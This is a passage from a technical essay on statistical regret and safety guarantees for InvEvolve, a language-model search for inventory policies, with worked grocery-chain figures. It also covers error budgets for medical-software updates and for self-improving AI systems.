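$$L_t(f_t) \ \ge\ G_t(f_t) - 2r_t(f_t) \ \ge\ \xi_t.$$

The second step is the definition of $\mathcal{C}_t$. The system could therefore have deployed $f_t$. If it deployed something else, that policy had an upper bound at least as high:

$$\hat\mu_t(d_t) + r_t(d_t) \ \ge\ \hat\mu_t(f_t) + r_t(f_t).$$

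From these facts Huang and colleagues derive

$$G_t(f_t) - G_t(d_t) \ \le\ 2r_t(f_t) + 2r_t(d_t).$$

In use, the found policy may do better than in replay by up to $\xi_t$, and the deployed policy may do worse by up to $\xi_t$. Adding these, and the tolerance between the found policy and the best one, gives their bound for the period:

$$V_t^* - V_t(d_t) \ \le\ \nu_t + 2r_t(f_t) + 2r_t(d_t) + 2\xi_t.$$

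The reference needs a separate line because it can count as the found policy and still fail the test. In that case $V_t^*$ is at most $\nu_t$. The deployed policy has a value of at least zero, so the shortfall is at most $\nu_t$.

### Summing to Theorem 3

Adding the bound over the horizon gives Theorem 3 of Huang and colleagues:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl( V_t^* - V_t(d_t) \bigr) \ \le\ \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl( \nu_t + 2r_t(f_t) + 2r_t(d_t) + 2\xi_t \bigr).$$

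This holds, together with safety in every period, with probability at least

$$1 - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Bigl[ \delta_t + (1-q_t)^J \Bigr].$$

Here $\delta_t$ is the probability that some interval fails in period $t$. The coverage $q_t$ is the smallest probability, over all possible earlier proposals, that a proposal falls in the target class. The probability that all $J$ proposals miss the class is therefore at most $(1-q_t)^J$. By the union bound, the probability that an interval fails or all proposals miss is at most $\delta_t + (1-q_t)^J$.

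Suppose the intervals fail with total probability 5% over 60 months and the coverage is 10%. With 20 proposals a month, there can be a 12% chance that all of them miss in a given month. Over 60 months these probabilities add up to more than 1, so the theorem gives no guarantee about the shortfall. With 100 proposals a month, the bound holds with probability at least 94.8%. If the number of comparisons also rises from 20 to 100, the radius grows only from $134 to $144.

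The proof gives a better guarantee for safety alone, because a missed search cannot make a deployment unsafe. The probability that all periods are safe is at least $1 - \sum_t \delta_t$, which is 95% in both cases.

Each round's failure probability has to shrink as the horizon grows. Thomas and colleagues first wrote that with a failure probability of $\delta$ per round, the chance of accepting any unsafe policy in $k$ rounds is at most $2\delta$. In *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, Thomas (2017) corrected this to $k\delta$ and noted that the true probability might be lower, but the rounds share training data, so one cannot multiply their success probabilities as if they were independent.

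### Removing one of the radius terms

The first radius term in the bound is unnecessary. The following argument uses only the definitions in Huang and colleagues' paper, although they do not make it themselves. On the clean event,

$$G_t(f_t) \ \le\ U_t(f_t) \ \le\ U_t(d_t) \ \le\ G_t(d_t) + 2r_t(d_t).$$

The found policy's replay gain is at most its upper bound. That is at most the deployed policy's upper bound, because the system deployed the policy with the highest one. The deployed policy's own replay gain is at most two radii below its upper bound. The found policy's radius never enters, and the period's bound becomes

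$$V_t^* - V_t(d_t) \ \le\ \nu_t + 2r_t(d_t) + 2\xi_t.$$

This is the standard argument for choosing by upper bounds. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) states it as a lemma that bounds the regret in one round by the width of the chosen option's interval. *Introduction to the Analysis of Probabilistic Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) uses the same step for functions with infinitely many possible shapes. The argument still holds with the safety test, because the found policy has passed the test and is among the options.

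For the grocery chain, the original bound on the month's shortfall is $20 + $268 + $268 + $80, or $636, and the shorter bound is $368. The actual shortfall is $150. Never changing the rule would cost $450, so the original bound doesn't guarantee that the chain saves anything, while the shorter one guarantees a saving of at least $82. If every month were like this one, the two bounds would total $38,160 and $22,080 over five years, compared with $27,000 for never changing the rule. Both bounds still grow in proportion to the number of months. They grow sublinearly only if the tolerance, the radius and the mismatch budget all shrink towards zero on average.

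Under these assumptions, the terms $2r_t + 2\xi_t$ cannot be any smaller. Suppose rule F has a replay gain of \$308, rule D has a replay gain of \$40, and both have an estimate of \$174, so each estimate is off by exactly one radius. Both rules just pass the safety test and their upper bounds tie, so the chain may deploy D. If D does \$40 worse in use than in replay and F would have done \$40 better, D saves nothing and F would have saved \$348. The loss of \$348 equals two radii plus twice the budget.

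A stronger assumption about drift would remove one $\xi_t$ from the period's bound. The budget covers the comparisons that the system makes, mostly between a policy and the reference. If it also covered the direct comparison of $f_t$ with $d_t$, their difference in use could exceed their difference in replay by at most $\xi_t$, and the bound would be $\nu_t + 2r_t(d_t) + \xi_t$.

### Choosing by the upper bound, the lower bound or the estimate

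The upper bound is one of three natural ways to choose among policies that have passed. If the system chose the highest lower bound instead, the same kind of argument would give

$$G_t(d_t) \ \ge\ L_t(d_t) \ \ge\ L_t(f_t) \ \ge\ G_t(f_t) - 2r_t(f_t),$$

so the loss would depend on the found policy's radius and not on the deployed policy's. Choosing the highest estimate would cost one radius of each. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, prove bounds with this pattern for a single choice from a fixed set of data.

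When all the radii are equal, the three methods choose the same policy. The radii are equal in the formal version of InvEvolve, which replays every policy on the same number of records and assumes the same range of gains. The methods can disagree when some policies have fewer usable records. Suppose a new rule relies on information that shops only recently started to collect, so the chain can replay it on only 300 records, which gives it a radius of $268. With an estimated saving of $320, it passes the safety test. Its upper bound of $588 is higher than the weekend rule's $534, even though the weekend rule has a higher estimate and a far higher lower bound.

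Trying the uncertain option makes sense in an ordinary bandit problem, where the decision maker learns about an option only by using it. Either the option turns out well or its interval soon narrows. The chain has less reason to try the uncertain rule, because it can replay both rules on next month's demand whichever one it deploys.

Xiao and colleagues show that all three methods have nearly the same worst-case loss when the data are fixed, so the worst case isn't enough to choose between them. In individual problems, choosing by the lower bound does well if at least one good option has plenty of observations, while choosing by the upper bound does well if the bad options are well measured and the good ones are not. Their simulations with 100 options produced both kinds of case. They also consider data in which a random subset of the options is well measured and the rest have one observation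 each. With 20 such options, their upper limit on the loss is smaller for choosing by the lower bound than for choosing by the upper bound, with probability at least 95%. This compares limits on the losses rather than the losses themselves, but it favours the lower bound when the options have very unequal amounts of data.

### Candidates shaped by the records

Everything so far depends on the clean event, which the language model makes harder to guarantee. The model receives the scores of its earlier proposals, so if the chain keeps replaying on the same records, the model can adapt its proposals to chance patterns in those records, such as a run of wet Saturdays. The resulting rules look better than they are, and counting the comparisons does not correct for this.

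Huang and colleagues prove that the clean event has probability at least $1-\delta_t$ if the records for each comparison are fresh given everything the system knew when it formed the proposal. New simulation runs and blocks of records reserved in advance meet this condition. They state that reusing the same records to guide the model and to test its proposals does not automatically meet it.

When the number of records is fixed, using fresh records for each comparison widens the radius. If the grocery chain split its 1,200 records into 20 separate blocks, each comparison would have 60 records and a radius of $599. Thomas and colleagues avoid most of this widening by using a fifth of the data to choose one candidate and the rest for a single safety test. For the chain, that would leave 960 records for the test and a radius of $127, slightly less than before because there is only one comparison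 to cover. But the chain would then choose among the 20 candidates using only 240 records, so it would more often send the wrong one to the test. *Policy Learning with Abstention* also splits the data this way.

In their experiments, Thomas and colleagues mostly reused test data from earlier rounds, accepting some dependence to get larger samples. They allowed an error rate of 5%, but fewer than 0.6% of the policies they declared safe in a simulated car-driving task were unsafe, and they saw no errors in a grid-navigation task or an advertising task. This is some evidence that limited reuse can be harmless. However, the old test data influenced later candidates mainly through the choice of which policy to run next. A language model that reads a replay summary after every proposal has many more chances to fit chance patterns in the records.

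### What the certifiable benchmark leaves out

The bound compares the deployed policy with the best policy in $\mathcal{C}_t$, but a truly safe policy may lie outside that class. When safety means doing at least as well as the reference, the definitions of Huang and colleagues also limit how much better such a policy can be, though they do not draw this conclusion.

Take a valid policy $\pi$ that is truly safe but not in $\mathcal{C}_t$. Since it is outside the class, its replay gain is less than $\xi_t + 2r_t(\pi)$. In use it can do at most $\xi_t$ better than in replay, so

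$$V_t(\pi) \ \le\ G_t(\pi) + \xi_t \ <\ 2\xi_t + 2r_t(\pi).$$

The class always contains the reference, so $V_t^*$ is at least zero. The best truly safe policy therefore beats the best certifiable one by at most $2\xi_t + 2r_t$, where $r_t$ is now a radius common to all policies. The mismatch budget must also cover policies that nobody has proposed, which is a stronger requirement than covering only the comparisons the system makes.

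For the chain, the limit is $348 a month. The limit also explains the earlier example, in which a chain with 118 shops gave up $500 a month with no measured shortfall. That example had no drift, and twice the radius was just over $500, so the loss was almost as large as it could be without appearing in the benchmark.

It would be natural to add this gap to the bound for the period, giving $\nu_t + 4r_t + 4\xi_t$. But the two losses cannot both reach their maximum in the same period. If the best truly safe policy is in $\mathcal{C}_t$, the gap is zero and the earlier bound applies. If it is outside, its value is less than $2\xi_t + 2r_t$, and the deployed policy's value is at least zero. In both cases, when the clean event holds and the search has succeeded,

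$$\max_{\pi \in \mathcal{S}_t} V_t(\pi) - V_t(d_t) \ \le\ \nu_t + 2r_t + 2\xi_t.$$

The chain's shortfall against the best truly safe rule is thus at most $368, the same limit as against the best certifiable one.

### When safety and value are separate quantities

The last argument fails if the safety requirement concerns something other than value, because the derivation uses the measured gain both to test safety and to limit how much better a policy can be than the reference. A policy that misses the safety margin has a small measured gain, so it can't be much better than the reference.

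Suppose the grocery chain instead requires that at least 95% of customers find what they came for. One ordering rule would save $900 per shop and serve 95.5% of customers. The estimate of the service level has a radius of one percentage point, so the rule passes only if its estimated service level is at least 96%, half a point above its true level. To be sure of passing, even with no drift, the rule's true service level must exceed 95% by at least two radii. It exceeds 95% by only half a point, so the radius would have to fall to a quarter of a point, which takes 16 times as many records. Until then the rule is outside the certifiable class, and the definition of the class does not limit the saving the chain forgoes. If the reference is the only certifiable rule, the hidden loss is the full $900 a month.

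A rule that serves exactly 95% of customers is safe, but no finite number of records gives it a margin of two radii. It might pass by chance in a given month, but the chain cannot count on that.

Amani and colleagues meet this difficulty in linear bandits where reward and safety depend on different unknown quantities. If the best action lies exactly on the safety limit, they cannot guarantee that it will be proven safe within a reasonable time. Their regret bound then grows roughly like $T^{2/3}$, compared with about $\sqrt{T}$ when the best action lies strictly inside the limit. Regret stays sublinear because reward in their setting changes gradually from one action to the next, so an action just inside the limit is worth almost as much as one on it. A chain choosing from a list of distinct ordering rules may have no such nearby option, and the next-best rule it can prove safe may save far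 less.

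## How estimation error adds up

The bound on one period's shortfall includes twice the confidence radius of the deployed policy. This radius depends mainly on the number of records. How fast the total grows over the horizon depends on whether records accumulate and whether the decision maker can safely reuse them.

### The parts of the radius

Huang and colleagues use the radius

$$r = B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2N/\delta)}{m}},$$

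where $B$ is the largest possible gain or loss on one record, $m$ is the number of records, $N$ is the number of comparisons in the period, and $\delta$ is the probability that at least one interval fails. Before the search starts, the system compares every other policy in its pool with the reference. Each proposal then needs two comparisons, one with the reference and one with the champion. With five classical rules, last period's policy and 60 proposals, $N = 5 + 120 = 125$. The table uses $\delta = 0.005$ and assumes no drift.

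| Records | Radius | Replay gain that guarantees a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.24B | impossible |
| 100 | 0.47B | 0.93B |
| 1,000 | 0.15B | 0.29B |
| 10,000 | 0.05B | 0.09B |

Making 125 comparisons instead of one widens the radius by only about a third. The radius is proportional to the range $B$, so doubling the largest possible loss on a single record doubles the radius, even if no record ever has a loss that large.

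Daily records are not independent, because today's stock depends on yesterday's orders, so Huang and colleagues suggest averaging the gains over blocks of at least a week. A 100-day history then gives about 14 blocks, as in the first row, where the radius is $1.24B$. No average can exceed $B$, so every lower bound is negative and no policy can pass. Even a policy that gained the maximum in every block would need 22 blocks to pass.

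For short histories, Huang and colleagues replace this radius with $t \cdot s/\sqrt{K}$, which is based on Student's t-distribution. Here $K$ is the number of blocks, $s$ is the standard deviation of the block averages, and $t$ is a multiplier that depends on $K$ and the permitted error. With 14 weekly blocks and the same permitted error, the radius is about $1.6s$. If $s$ is $0.1B$, the radius is about $0.16B$, or about an eighth of the Hoeffding radius.

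The smaller radius depends on the spread in the observed data, and 14 weeks of data may not include a rare disaster. The radius is exact only if the block averages are independent and normally distributed. Huang and colleagues call the method a screening heuristic and say it does not support their guarantee unless a separate holdout, sample split or calibration step restores validity. In their simulated tests with 100 days of history, InvEvolve beat the best classical rule in 25 of 30 cases, but Theorem 3 does not cover the version that used this adjustment.

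### Fixed and accumulating records

Suppose the decision maker has 1,000 records in each period and discards them afterwards. The radius stays at $0.15B$ and each period adds $0.29B$ to the bound, so the total added grows in proportion to $T$ and is about $29B$ over 100 periods.

If the decision maker keeps every record, period $t$ has $1{,}000\,t$ of them, and the radius shrinks to $r_1/\sqrt{t}$. The total is then

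$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} 2r_t \;=\; 2r_1 \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{1}{\sqrt{t}} \;\le\; 4r_1\sqrt{T}.$$

Over 100 periods, the second total is about $5.5B$. The first period still adds $0.29B$, but the last adds only $0.03B$. Over 400 periods, the first total is about $118B$ and the second about $11B$, so quadrupling the horizon quadruples the first total and roughly doubles the second. These figures ignore changes in the logarithm.

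The grocery chain tests its rules on six months of records, which gives a radius of $134 and adds $268 to the bound each month, or about $16,100 over five years. If it also kept all later records, the radius terms would add up to about $7,500. The tolerance and the mismatch budget would still add $100 a month, so the five-year bound would fall from $22,080 to about $13,500. This reduction assumes that records from five years ago still predict next month's demand to within $40. It also depends on replay, which lets every record improve the estimate for every policy. The errors add up differently when only deployed policies yield data.

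### Dividing the error probability among the periods

An error probability of 0.005 per period allows a total of 0.5 over 100 periods, which is far too high. To keep the total error probability at 0.05, the decision maker can allot 0.0005 to each period. This widens each radius by 10% and raises the total for accumulating records from $5.5B$ to $6.0B$.

Equal shares require a known horizon. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes schedules that work without one, for a system that modifies itself and adopts a change only if a statistical test supports it. One schedule gives test $k$ the share $\delta/[k(k+1)]$. Since $1/[k(k+1)] = 1/k - 1/(k+1)$, the shares never add up to more than $\delta$. Another schedule uses $6\delta/(\pi^2k^2)$.

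When the first schedule is applied to periods, period 100 gets about a hundredth of an equal share. The radius depends on the logarithm of the share, so in that period it is 16% wider than with equal shares, and the total over 100 periods is about 5% higher.

The smaller shares also make a real improvement more likely to fail its test. Wu, Yin and colleagues calculated the chance that an improvement of 0.10 passes within 512 observations when each observation is either −1 or +1. The chance falls from 28.7% at an error level of 0.05 to 4.6% at the level of the tenth test, $0.05/110$. More efficient tests exist, but even the best possible test at that stricter level would pass the improvement at most 14.6% of the time. By their formula for a Hoeffding test, about 2,000 records are enough for an 80% chance of passing on the first attempt, and about 4,500 are enough on the hundredth.

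### Intervals that hold at every sample size

Hoeffding's inequality applies to a single check of a sample whose size was fixed in advance. If the chain checks a rule after every new batch of records and deploys it the first time the lower bound is high enough, each check adds another chance of error.

A *confidence sequence* solves this problem. It supplies an interval for every sample size, and all the intervals contain the true value together with probability at least $1-\delta$. The corresponding test can take the form of a bet. The decision maker starts with a stake of 1 and scales each record's gain $X_i$ to lie between −1 and 1. After $n$ records the stake is

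$$E_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 + \lambda X_i),$$

where $\lambda$ is a fraction between 0 and 1, set before the test begins. If the new policy is no better than the old one, the expected stake never rises. Ville's inequality then limits the probability that the stake *ever* reaches $1/\alpha$ to at most $\alpha$. The decision maker can look after every record and accept the policy as soon as the stake reaches that level, which is 20 for $\alpha = 0.05$ and 2,200 for the tenth test above.

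A single confidence sequence covers all periods for a policy that stays in the pool, such as a classical ordering rule, so the policy does not need a new share of the error probability each month. This works only if the policy's average gain stays the same. Every new candidate still needs its own share.

Early stopping also saves data. *Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares several edited versions of a program with the current one on a fixed set of tasks. All versions go through the tasks in the same random order, so each score of the current program can be used in every comparison. In six recorded runs in which a language model rewrote its own system prompt, a version of the method that also reuses scores from earlier rounds reached a correct verdict in every round after reading 19.4% of the scores on average. A method that assumed the worst about every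 unread score needed 39.9%. Wang and colleagues also prove that if the error levels of the rounds add up to at most $\alpha$, the chance of any wrong verdict in the whole run is at most $\alpha$. The guarantee covers only the tasks in the set.

### When the same records guide and judge the search

The radius no longer protects the decision maker if the search can adapt to chance errors in the test records. Suppose the chain has one month of records from its 200 shops, and the language model proposes a change for each shop in turn. Each change is worthless on average because it gains or loses $900 with equal probability. After receiving all 200 scores, the model proposes a rule that keeps only the changes that showed a gain. Under this rule, about 100 shops show a gain of $900 and the rest show no change, so the rule appears to save $450 per shop. With 201 comparisons a month, the radius is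 $362, so the lower bound is $88. The rule passes the chain's test, which requires $40, although its true saving is zero.

The union bound covered the 201 rules that the chain tested. But the last rule depended on the scores, and different scores would have led to a different one of $2^{200}$ possible rules. A union bound over all of these would need a radius larger than the full range of \$1,000, so no rule could pass.

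*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) describes the possible histories as a tree. If the developer learns only whether each version passed, the tree has two branches after every test. With 60 tests it contains about $10^{18}$ possible candidates. A union bound over all of them gives a radius of $0.31B$ at 1,000 records, compared with $0.14B$ for 60 candidates fixed in advance. Showing the developer exact scores would create far more branches, so some methods limit what the developer learns.

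Using fresh records or splitting the data instead keeps the test records separate from the search. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) test each new version of a medical algorithm only on patient data that arrive after the manufacturer has proposed it. This delays the approval of good versions until enough new data have arrived.

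These remedies can also change how fast the total grows. If the chain tests each new candidate only on the latest period's 1,000 records, its test data never accumulate, and the total over 100 periods is again about $29B$. Suppose instead that it keeps a growing holdout that the language model cannot read, and reveals only which of 60 candidates it deployed, if any. Each period then has 61 possible outcomes, so $t$ periods have $61^t$ possible histories. A union bound over those histories adds about $t\ln 61$ to the logarithm, while the number of records also grows in proportion to $t$. The radius therefore never falls below about $0.09B$, and the total grows linearly, reaching about $19B$ after 100 periods.

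Counting every history is very cautious, and better methods may exist. Feng and colleagues mention techniques from differential privacy, which limit how much each answer reveals about the test data. However, these techniques cannot evaluate a version that relies on measurements missing from the old data. The $\sqrt{T}$ total is straightforward only when the candidates do not depend on the test data, as with a fixed list of ordering rules.

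### Bio-creep in medical software

Feng and colleagues studied the repeated approval of updates to software that classifies patients as sick or healthy. The software's *sensitivity* is the share of sick patients it identifies as sick, and its *specificity* is the share of healthy patients it identifies as healthy. The study considered an update acceptable if it improved one measure and did not lower the other by more than 0.05. Drug researchers call the gradual decline that such a margin allows over repeated updates *bio-creep*.

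In the main simulation, a manufacturer proposed a new version at each of 200 time steps. Each version was 0.025 worse than the approved one on one measure and 0.0125 better on the other, with the two measures switching roles each time. Every proposal was therefore acceptable, but two approvals in a row lowered both measures by 0.0125. The table gives averages over 50 runs, and the number of approved versions includes the first.

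| Approval policy | Versions approved | Final specificity | Final sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first version | 1.00 | 0.787 | 0.788 |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 9.86 | 0.719 | 0.715 |
| Compare with the first version | 2.22 | 0.778 | 0.779 |
| Compare with all approved versions, with an error budget | 1.96 | 0.781 | 0.778 |

Comparing each update with the latest approved version led to a loss of about seven percentage points on both measures. More accurate tests would not have prevented this, because the losses were within the allowed margin.

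Comparing proposals only with the first version has a different weakness, which is that the software can lose gains it has already made. In another simulation, the proposals improved for 15 steps, then alternated between ten steps of getting worse and ten of getting better. The policy that compared them only with the first version ended at 0.749 on both measures, while the policy with the error budget ended at 0.799. Both did better than the first version, which scored 0.697. Always testing against the same reference protects a decision maker from falling below it, but a large shortfall against the best policy can still build up.

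The error budget in these simulations allowed an expected 0.2 bad approvals within a moving window of 15 steps. When a test leaves the window, its share of the budget becomes available again. Over 200 steps this permits an expected two or three bad approvals, which is much weaker than a guarantee for the whole run. With an unlimited window the budget would only shrink, a problem known as *alpha-death*.

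The more cautious policies performed worse when the proposals were good. In a simulation of 20 steps where each proposal improved both measures by 0.04, average performance over the run was 0.753 with the error budget, 0.770 when each proposal was compared with the latest version, and 0.790 when every proposal was approved. Feng and colleagues conclude that a fully automatic policy cannot both control errors indefinitely and approve updates quickly, and suggest that experts do a full review every couple of years. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) adds that such error budgets hold only if the data distribution stays the same throughout.

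### The Safe Exploration Algorithm

The Safe Exploration Algorithm (SEA), a ranking method, switches to a new policy only when that policy's lower bound on performance reaches the current policy's upper bound, so it allows no margin for loss. In *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020) prove that at any given time SEA avoids deploying a worse policy with probability at least $1-2\delta$. They set $\delta = 0.05$, which makes this probability at least 90%.

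The 90% confidence level applies to a single check, but the algorithm considers a deployment after every round, and some experiments ran for a million rounds. At a 10% chance of error per check, the union bound on the chance of at least one error reaches 100% after ten checks. The proof also uses intervals that hold for a policy chosen independently of the records, but the algorithm trains each new policy on the same records it uses to judge it.

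Jagerman and colleagues observed no worse deployments in the experiments, which suggests that the intervals were much wider than necessary. A variant that ignored the intervals and compared only the estimates also never fell below the baseline. On one text-classification dataset with accurate feedback, this variant collected about 322,000 more reward than the baseline over a million rounds, compared with 282,000 more for the version with intervals.

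The method with intervals also missed improvements. When simulated users clicked almost at random, it never deployed a new ranking policy on two of the three datasets, while a method without safety limits learned to outperform the baseline. On the third dataset, the method without safety limits fell below the baseline early in training, so withholding deployment protected users from worse rankings.

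### One error budget for a sequence of updates

For self-improving AI systems, Wu, Yin and colleagues prove that if the error probabilities allotted to all tests add up to at most $\delta$, the probability of adopting any change that brings no improvement during the whole run is at most $\delta$. The tests need not be independent, but each must be valid given everything that came before it. By contrast, the test in *PACE* (2026) limits the error for each candidate separately. At a 5% level, 60 worthless candidates could lead to an average of three false acceptances.

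Wu, Yin and colleagues tested their budget on a program that adjusts the settings of a numerical integration routine, in 2,000 simulated runs of 40 rounds. Adopting every change that did well in a quick screening led to at least one false acceptance in 76.5% of the runs. The overall budget produced no false acceptances, but neither did a plain 5% test for each change, which needed fewer evaluations.

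In four synthetic settings, the overall budget reduced the share of runs with errors from 3.35–3.95% to 0.15–0.20%. Nearly all the errors it prevented were acceptances of changes that had no effect. But the stricter guarantee also led the system to reject more of the useful changes, and final performance was lower in all four settings.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) limits the expected *share* of accepted updates that are unacceptably worse than the version they replace. Each test uses up part of the budget, equal to the test's error level divided by one plus the number of updates accepted so far. After nine acceptances, a test can therefore use an error level ten times as high as before the first, for the same part of the budget, which counteracts alpha-death. The method also raises the standard of evidence for reused test records,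 and its guarantee requires that reuse inflate the scores by no more than this correction.

On three benchmarks with two language models, the average share of accepted updates that were worse fell to 2.78%, from 45.59% when the system accepted any update with a higher score. The largest drop in performance during a run shrank from about 5 percentage points to 0.05. But limiting the share of bad updates does not make every period safe. With a limit of 5%, a run with 20 accepted updates may include one that is bad. Gao and colleagues also compare each update with the current version, and their method can allow small losses, so bio-creep remains possible in principle.

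An error budget for an unlimited run can also limit how many real improvements are accepted. Suppose no test result is more than $L$ times as likely for a real improvement as for a worthless change. A worthless change passes test $k$ with probability at most $\alpha_k$, so a real improvement passes with probability at most $L\alpha_k$. If the levels $\alpha_k$ add up to $\delta$, the expected number of real improvements accepted over the whole run is at most $L\delta$, however many the search finds. Wu, Yin and colleagues prove a result of this kind and note that increasing the amount of evidence from test to test can avoid this limit.

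How soon this matters for the Hoeffding test depends on the number of records. With 125 comparisons per period, a total error probability of 0.05, the $\delta/[t(t+1)]$ schedule and 25 fresh records per period, the radius exceeds $B$ from period 7 onwards, so no policy can pass again. With 1,000 fresh records per period, the radius would take more than $10^{100}$ periods to exceed $B$.

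## When the search misses the good safe policies

The bound on one period's shortfall assumes that the search proposed a policy close to the best certifiable one, but sometimes the search misses all such policies. In the grocery chain's example, the best certifiable rule would have saved $450 per shop, but nobody proposed it. More demand records can reduce the loss from misjudging a policy, but they can't reduce this loss, because the chain still can't choose a rule that isn't on its list. Only more or better proposals can reduce this loss.

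### The chance that every proposal misses

Huang and colleagues assume that each proposal is certifiable and within the tolerance $\nu$ of the best with probability at least $q$, the coverage, whatever the language model has proposed before and however those proposals scored. Let $M_j$ be the event that the first $j$ proposals all miss. For that to happen, the first $j-1$ must miss and then the next one must miss too, so

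$$\Pr(M_j) = \Pr(M_{j-1}) \cdot \Pr(\text{proposal } j \text{ misses} \mid M_{j-1}) \ \le\ (1-q)\,\Pr(M_{j-1}).$$

Applying this step $J$ times gives a failure probability of at most $(1-q)^J$. The proposals need not be independent.

With $q = 0.05$ and $J = 60$, a month's search fails with probability at most 4.6%. Over 12 months the union bound gives about 55%. (If the months were independent and each failed with probability 4.6%, the true figure would be 43%.) To keep the yearly total to 5%, the chain needs about 107 proposals a month. In general, a total failure probability of $\beta$ over $T$ periods requires

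$$J \ \ge\ \frac{\ln(T/\beta)}{-\ln(1-q)} \ \approx\ \frac{\ln(T/\beta)}{q}.$$

Extending the guarantee from one year to five therefore raises the requirement only from 107 proposals a month to 139. Low coverage raises it much more, since at $q = 0.01$ even a one-year guarantee requires 546 proposals a month. Going from 60 to 107 proposals widens InvEvolve's radius by less than 3%, provided that the same set of records can be used for all of them.

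Requiring coverage to hold after any run of misses is a strong condition. Suppose 10% of the model's proposals hit the target for half of all products, and none do for the other half. Its first proposal hits 5% of the time on average. But the chance that 60 proposals all miss is about 50%, because such long runs usually come from products for which the model never hits the target.

In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the model uses some of its budget of 60 commands to read files and test the five classical rules. If only 20 of those commands tested new policies, a coverage of 5% would allow a failure probability of 36%.

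### What a failed search costs

The full-horizon theorem requires the search to succeed in every period. Over five years at 60 proposals a month, the failure probabilities add up to 2.8, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the shortfall. But even when the search fails, the system still deploys a policy at least as good as the reference as long as the confidence intervals hold. That month's shortfall is then at most $V_t^*$, the best certifiable policy's gain over the reference.

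This leads to a bound on the expected shortfall, which follows from Huang and colleagues' assumptions although they do not state it. Let $D$ be the largest possible shortfall in one period, which the chain might suffer if an interval fails. Taking $V_t^*$ as fixed before the search starts, and the same radius for every policy,

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[V_t^* - V_t(d_t)\bigr] \ \le\ \nu_t + 2r_t + 2\xi_t + (1-q_t)^J\, V_t^* + \delta_t D.$$

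For the chain, 60 comparisons a month give a radius of \$141, so the first three terms come to \$381. Failed searches add \$21 and failed intervals add \$2, for a total of \$404 a month. Over five years that is about \$24,200, compared with \$27,000 for never changing the rule. This gives the chain a useful guarantee, which the theorem did not, but the guarantee holds only on average.

With a fixed number of proposals, the search term grows in proportion to $T$. The chain can prevent this by making more proposals over time. If it makes enough in month $t$ to keep the failure probability below $1/t$, the search term is at most $V^*(1 + \ln T)$, where $V^*$ is the largest of the monthly gains $V_t^*$. At a coverage of 5%, this takes 80 proposals in month 60 and 135 in month 1,000.

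### A looser tolerance is easier to hit

Widening the tolerance raises the coverage because more policies count as found, but the tolerance itself then adds more to the bound. The table shows this trade-off for invented coverage figures. The last three columns give the tolerance plus the expected loss from failed searches, in dollars a month, when the best certifiable rule saves $450.

| Tolerance (dollars) | Coverage | 20 proposals | 60 proposals | 600 proposals |
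|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% | 373 | 251 | 6 |
| 20 | 5% | 181 | 41 | 20 |
| 60 | 15% | 77 | 60 | 60 |
| 120 | 30% | 120 | 120 | 120 |

The chain gets its best bound at a tolerance of $60 with 20 proposals, and at $5 with 600. The system never uses the tolerance when it searches or deploys. The expected bound holds for every tolerance at once, so the chain can take the lowest figure in each column.

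It can do better still by combining the rows. If $q(\nu)$ is the coverage at tolerance $\nu$, the expected loss from an imperfect search is at most

$$\int_0^{V^*} \bigl(1 - q(\nu)\bigr)^J \, d\nu,$$

because the integrand bounds the probability that the best proposal falls short by more than $\nu$. If the coverage is zero below \$5 and then stays constant from each row of the table to the next, the integral for 60 proposals is about \$15, compared with \$41 from the best single row.

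### Keeping what earlier searches found

InvEvolve starts each period with last period's policy in the pool. Huang and colleagues point out that the pool may therefore contain a near-best policy even when none of the new proposals is near-best, but their probability bound does not account for this.

The credit can be large. If conditions never change and the chain keeps every good rule it finds, it needs only one successful search rather than one every month. If each search fails with probability at most $m$, the expected number of failed months before the first success is at most $m/(1-m)$. At $m = 4.6\%$, failed searches cost about \$22 over the whole horizon instead of \$21 every month. If the best rule changed once a year and the chain had to start again, the five-year cost would be about \$109, compared with \$1,244 if it kept nothing.

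InvEvolve keeps only the policy it deployed. If the search finds an excellent policy but another has a higher upper bound, InvEvolve deploys the other and discards the excellent one. The deployed policy can be worse by up to two radii plus twice the mismatch budget, and if later searches fail, a still worse policy can replace it in the same way. The safety test stops this decline at the reference. Archiving every policy that has passed the test would prevent most of the decline, but it would require one more comparison a month for each archived policy.

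Huang and colleagues built such a collection in one experiment on a classical problem with steady demand. They ran ten searches in a row and added the best policy from each to the starting set for the next. They preferred this to a single search with 200 commands, which would have given the model a very long text to process. Two runs each produced a new variant of the capped base-stock rule, which orders up to a fixed target but limits the size of each order. One variant orders only a fraction of the gap to the target and raises the limit when the gap is large. Its cost was more than 2% below the original rule's in 41 of 96 scenarios and more than 2% above it in 8.

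### Where InvEvolve's coverage comes from

Huang and colleagues trained a language model by reinforcement learning on ten inventory problems. The model earned a reward of 1 if its rule was valid and cost less than the best of the five classical rules, and 0 otherwise.

Their Theorem 1 describes an idealised form of this training. Call a valid policy good if its chance of earning the reward on a random training problem reaches some threshold, and suppose that all other policies fall short of the threshold by at least $\gamma$. Each training step multiplies a policy's probability by $\exp(\eta \times \text{estimated success rate})$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. After $K$ steps, the ratio of bad to good probability is at most

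$$\rho_K = \frac{P_0(\text{bad})}{P_0(\text{good})}\, \exp\bigl\{-\eta\,(K\gamma - 2\varepsilon_K)\bigr\},$$

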